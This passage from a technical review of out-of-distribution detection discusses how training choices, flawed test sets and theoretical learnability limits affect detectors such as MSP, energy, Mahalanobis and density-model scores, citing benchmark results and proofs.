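How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. Zhang and colleagues tested several data augmentations, which alter the training images to make them more varied. On ImageNet-1K, the augmentation AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points for MSP and 4.0 points for ASH. This brought ASH to 82.16%, the best result in the 2023 benchmark.

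RegMixup, which also trains on blends of two images and their labels, had a different effect. On ImageNet-200, it raised MSP's near-OOD result from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. Since ASH computes an energy score from its altered features, this suggests that softened labels can help MSP while hurting energy scores. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet-1K, where RegMixup raised ASH's near-OOD result by 0.3 points and lowered its far-OOD result by 0.4.

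Label smoothing, a common part of recent ImageNet recipes, could have the same effect. It takes a small share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log p_y - \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

The second term is α times the part of the negative energy that depends only on the softmax probabilities. The rest of the negative energy is the average logit.

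Ordinary training makes this part of the energy larger on ID images by pushing the probabilities of the wrong classes towards zero. Label smoothing penalises that directly. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, an ideal network gives each wrong class a probability of 0.0001, which makes this part about 9.2. A network that gives all classes equal probability has the minimum value, 6.9.

The ceiling applies only to training images. If average logits are similar, an unfamiliar image with less even probabilities among the rejected classes can exceed 9.2 and be scored as more familiar than an ID image. MSP is less affected because its target of 0.9 is still close to its maximum. This is a plausible reason why energy does worse than MSP on some ImageNet networks, but confirming it would require training the same network with and without label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues did not test label smoothing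 separately.

Training length also matters. Zhu and colleagues measured energy's FPR95 throughout training on CIFAR-10 and found that it was best partway through. In one 100-epoch run, detection was already good at epoch 60, then worsened while test accuracy and test loss kept improving. They attribute this to the network memorising atypical training images, which makes it more confident on unfamiliar images too.

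Their remedy estimates how large the training loss would be if the network misclassified its atypical images, then fine-tunes the network back to that loss. On CIFAR-10, this reduced energy's average FPR95 from 42.7% to 33.3% and accuracy from 94.0% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by only 4.4 points and accuracy fell by ten points. A second version finds a reduced network for detection and keeps the original for classification. This avoids the accuracy loss but slightly lowers AUROC on CIFAR-100.

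Training methods designed to improve detection have done best on small images. In the 2023 benchmark, LogitNorm reached 92.33% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, well above every score in the main table. But on ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD result was 74.62%, lower than that of MSP on an ordinary network.

Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 88.30%, but its far-OOD AUROC of 81.41% was lower than that of nearest neighbours on an ordinary network. Its auxiliary images closely resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets, although the two share no classes.

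### Faults in the test sets

An OOD set may contain objects from the ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) reported that this was common in OOD test sets for ImageNet and created NINCO as a cleaner alternative. More than half of the images in some older sets showed ID objects, according to a summary in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026).

ID images mislabelled as OOD lower the measured score of a detector that classifies them correctly. If half of an OOD set consists of ID images, even a perfect detector would do no better than chance on that half, so its measured AUROC would be 0.75. A detector that rejects unusual-looking photographs of known objects could score higher on this test than one that recognises the objects.

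SSB-hard has a different fault. Its classes come from ImageNet-21K, which many transformers are pretrained on, so these networks may already have learned to recognise the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

Balachandran found a third fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. Memos were the OOD class, but the network had been trained on them and the detector's ID data included them. The detector measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off, then fits a Gaussian to those changes on ID data. It correctly scored memos as ID, so its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on the network's ordinary features rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

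The proposed test for this kind of leak compares two detectors. One is a linear classifier that uses labels to separate ID from OOD examples, and the other uses only ID data. A leak is likely if the linear classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the ID-only detector has one below 0.65. In controlled cases on CIFAR networks, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

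Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard image pairs. It flagged only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which is a hard pair but not a leak. The 0.326 result is therefore no reason to doubt the OpenOOD figures. But the test cannot detect ID objects in an OOD set. Two of the 24 pairs, one for each network architecture, used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and STL-10 as the OOD set, and the test flagged neither, although the two sets share nine of their ten classes.

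### A test on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used photographs of apple leaves in five classes (four diseases and healthy leaves). A ResNet-18 classified them with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The OOD sets were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
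| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Additional "OOD" class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

MSP did no better than guessing on cars or flowers, and replacing it with energy barely changed the results. The paper's results do not support its claim that energy's improvement is meaningful. The paper also reports two poor values for MSP on flowers, 0.415 in its main results and 0.58 in a later analysis, so one of them is probably wrong.

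The features explain at most part of the failure, since the distance to the five nearest training images on the same network had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers. Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, even though a person would call cars the more distant OOD set.

The last three methods trained on the same 1,600 auxiliary images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The paper presents the additional OOD class method as an upper bound because it requires labelled OOD examples. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning also require knowing which images are OOD, so this simple method belongs in the main comparison. However, it started from ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the apple-leaf classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

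### The missing density models

Zhang and colleagues left out density models of pixels because the benchmark assumes an ID classifier and these models need their own architectures and training. They also judged such models generally less competitive, and in 2023 they knew of none that had scaled to ImageNet. The closest method in the benchmark is OpenGAN, which learns to tell real features from generated ones. It scored 53.71% on near-OOD and 54.61% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Because OpenGAN is not a density model, these results are weak evidence about how well likelihoods would perform.

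Results on individual dataset pairs allow a rough comparison for CIFAR. With the benchmark's CIFAR-10 classifiers, MSP has an AUROC of 87.2% on CIFAR-100 and 91.5% on SVHN. The likelihood ratio between two Glow models reached 66.8% and 93.9% on the same pairs, so it was competitive only on SVHN, the far-OOD set. The diffusion-based detector DUO is clearly ahead of these classifiers only on SVHN, which is similar to how it compared with those in the previous section.

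These figures again come from separate experiments. The diffusion results on ImageNet-200 in the previous section cannot substitute for ImageNet results, because those models estimate densities of features from a large pretrained encoder instead of pixels.

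## Can any score work without assumptions about what the unfamiliar data look like?

In their 2021 paper on failures of deep generative models, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than random chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Every score, including one built from ID data alone, therefore relies on such an assumption, usually an unstated one.

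### Building OOD data that defeats a score

Any fixed score that is high for familiar inputs fails on some distribution that differs from the ID one. An example is the distribution made by drawing ID inputs and keeping only those with the top 10% of scores. A random ID input can score higher than one of these inputs only if it is also in the top 10%, and then it does so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.05. The same construction applies to MSP, energy, a likelihood or a likelihood ratio, however well the underlying models fit the data.

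Inputs that also occur in the ID data arguably should not count as OOD. If they are excluded, a detector that accepts exactly the inputs the ID distribution can produce is perfect, but a finite training set does not show exactly which inputs those are. If the detector accepts even one other input, it will miss every sample from an OOD distribution concentrated on that input. Hein and colleagues found such inputs for MSP by searching near noise images.

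### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They used the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies whether a learner's error approaches the best achievable as its training data grows. Here the learner sees only labelled ID examples and chooses a classifier h that names a class or answers "OOD". If a share α of test inputs is OOD, the classifier's risk is

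$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where the two terms on the right are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a given collection of ID and OOD pairs if some algorithm approaches the lowest possible risk on all of them, at a common rate and for every α.

Overlap generally rules this out. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. Accepting the shared stretch costs 0.5α and rejecting it costs 0.5(1 − α), so the better choice depends on how common OOD inputs are. The learner never sees any and cannot know. From this, Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition:

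$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

In words, the available classifiers must include one that is nearly the best on both ID and OOD inputs. In the example, the right-hand side is zero, but the best risk at α = 0.5 is 0.25.

OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. In ordinary classification, learning is possible when the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs they can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that this same limit makes OOD detection unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs, if any given input can be rejected by some classifier and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, including those scored by MSP or energy, detection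 over all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Fang and colleagues count this as theoretical support for those scores, but the support is weak. The number of possible CIFAR-sized images is finite but huge, about 10^7398. With a single ID class, the detector would have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing these images into ID and OOD, which no real network can do.

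*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows for AUROC that ranking inputs instead of choosing a threshold does not avoid the problem. Suppose the ID data follow a standard normal distribution, and the OOD data have the same spread but a mean of either 2 or −2. If the mean is 2, the best score ranks lower values as more likely to be ID and has an AUROC of 0.92, but the same score has an AUROC of 0.08 if the mean is −2. Scoring by closeness to zero gives 0.86 in both cases, which is a sensible compromise but not the best score for either.

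More restrictive assumptions make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also relax the definition of learning to let the number of examples needed depend on the distributions.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
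| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

If we assume only that in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, compared with a 50% error rate for guessing. The result in the first row also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever a perfect detector exists.

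If a gap of τ separates ID from OOD data, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold. If the ID density is smooth, it cannot drop suddenly to zero, so regions where it is high must be some distance from any OOD data. A learner can then estimate the ID density and reject inputs where the estimate is low, which gives Bishop's rule a guarantee.

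These guarantees can require impossible amounts of data. If ID inputs fill a ball of radius 2τ in 3,072 dimensions, each training image covers at most 1/2^3072 of its volume, so covering half would take more than 10^900 images. Real photographs vary in far fewer directions, but nobody knows how many images would be needed to cover them. For near-OOD data, where the two distributions may overlap, Fang and colleagues leave the question open.

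### Densities depend on coordinates

Even exact knowledge of the ID density would not settle which inputs are unfamiliar, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Stretching the space changes densities, as in a normalizing flow. If an invertible function f maps x to z, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|}$$

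In one dimension, let f be the cumulative distribution function of x, which gives the probability of a value no larger than x. Its slope is p_X(x), so the new density is p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1 everywhere. For a standard normal variable, the densities at 0 and 3 are 0.40 and 0.004. The mapping moves these points to 0.5 and 0.9987, where both have density 1. It loses no information, yet the density no longer ranks any input above another. The typicality test accepts everything, because every log-density equals the average. In higher dimensions, the same result follows from applying to each coordinate its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier coordinates.

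A likelihood ratio does not change, because the same determinant divides both densities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,/\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|}{p_0(x)\,/\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Le Lan and Dinh also prove two stronger results. For almost any continuous positive score, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score at every point, so changing coordinates can even reverse the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates swaps the densities of any two chosen points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring a flow's latent vectors to follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine which images get a high latent density.

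The paper's example in ordinary pixel space is an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with about one white pixel in a thousand. The near-black colours occupy a thousand times more volume than the white ones, so the two have equal density. (The paper gives the white share as 1001^−3, but its densities require 1/1001.) A particular dark grey has a lower density, so a density rule flags that grey and accepts white, even though a person would pick out the white pixels as unusual.

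The argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's output should not depend on how the input is encoded. This principle is reasonable for photographs, whose pixel values already depend on camera settings and resizing. But the argument does not explain why models assign higher pixel densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN has the same problem, even though it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, where the arbitrary choice is how finely to divide the inputs.

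The gap τ and the smoothness conditions also depend on coordinates, so choosing pixels or a network's features already assumes something about OOD data. A likelihood ratio does not depend on coordinates, but it needs a second distribution, and *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* leaves open how to design one that works against many OOD sets.

### What classifier scores measure

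Li and colleagues argue that a better formula cannot fix scores taken from a classifier trained only on ID classes. MSP and similar scores measure how uncertain the label is, and feature distances measure how atypical the features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the OOD class, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning how cats differ from dogs. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

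To find out how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K classes that are absent from the usual 1,000. For each pair, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD features. They then identified two sources of error in the Mahalanobis score:

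- **Indistinguishable features**: the amount by which the oracle's AUROC falls short of 1.
- **Irrelevant features**: the AUROC that the Mahalanobis score gains when it uses only the feature directions best suited to that OOD set. Li and colleagues found these by analysing ID and OOD features together and keeping the best of 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions.

Choosing the right directions added more than ten points of AUROC on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer without OOD examples cannot know which directions to keep.

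Li and colleagues call the first kind of error irreducible, but that is too strong, because their oracle is linear and a nonlinear detector might separate features that the oracle cannot. The second kind of error is a practical example of the general limit, because the best score depends on the OOD data.

Balachandran found a similar gap in a study of document and text classifiers. For one newsgroup held out of training, detectors that had no OOD examples had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier with labelled examples reached 0.88. The gap was smaller for held-out document types. For scientific papers, for example, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.86 and the linear classifier 0.96, though the classifier used a different set of measurements.

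Label uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of OOD data, because it can be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ID, but their correct label is unclear. Scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of stripes as about ID images. In a language test, a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own data. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than guessing.

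### Larger networks and density models

Scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% of OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network, while the maximum logit accepted 80.4% and 44.8%. Even with the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, and the best of six ordinary scores was lower still. Some networks improved suddenly after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD classes.

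Density models do not solve the problem either, because p(x) is not the same as the probability that x is OOD. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID data come from a standard normal distribution and OOD data from one with a mean of 2. A model with the correct mean of zero has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.92, even though the model then fits the ID data very badly.

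They found the same conflict in real models. A Gaussian mixture fitted to ResNet-50 features detected ImageNet-OOD better as they replaced its fitted covariance with a cruder one, even though it described the ID data less well. Among RealNVP flows trained on CelebA faces, detection of CIFAR-10 eventually got worse as the fit improved. The Diffusion Transformer they tested did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on Textures, whose images it could often reconstruct accurately.

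Probabilities also depend on which differences between images are modelled. Suppose half the ID images show dogs, spread evenly across 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly across ten. A model of breed frequencies assigns each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, but this difference doesn't help detect aeroplanes. Typicality similarly depends on which quantity is measured. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is atypical if one measures a vector's length, but typical if one measures the average of its coordinates.

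Li and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input is under the OOD distribution, so their proposal also needs an assumption about OOD data.

### How much the limits matter in practice

The impossibility proofs cover every OOD distribution that the assumptions allow, including contrived ones. Similar "no free lunch" theorems apply to ordinary classification, which still works because real tasks are not arbitrary. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks for the same reason. This is a good answer to the general theorems, but it does not cover systems whose users are trying to fool them. It also does not resolve the dog example, because dogs could easily appear among a cat classifier's inputs in ordinary use.

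Engineers can also state their assumptions and partly test them. They can use ID data to estimate roughly how far the ID region extends, but they need OOD examples to check whether there is a gap around it. Results on one set of examples may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on outliers improved detection on most OOD sets but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes.

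A third reply is that many users want to avoid wrong answers, whatever their cause. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs c. The best rule is to refuse whenever the chance of a correct label is below 1 − c. If every OOD input belongs to an unknown class, that chance is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \big(1-P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\big)\,\max_k\, p(k\mid x,\text{ID})$$

MSP estimates the second factor. When OOD inputs are rare and do not resemble ID ones, the first factor is close to 1 for most inputs, and MSP is nearly the right score. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe then matter less. It may be sensible to refuse an ID photograph with several objects, and there is no need to refuse a night-time photograph that the classifier labels correctly.

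MSP still misses every dog that the network confidently labels as a truck. Research on classifiers that may refuse to answer offers little protection here, since Fang and colleagues note that its theory mainly concerns errors on ID inputs. The number of confident errors on OOD inputs depends on which of those inputs arrive, and that cannot be determined from ID data.
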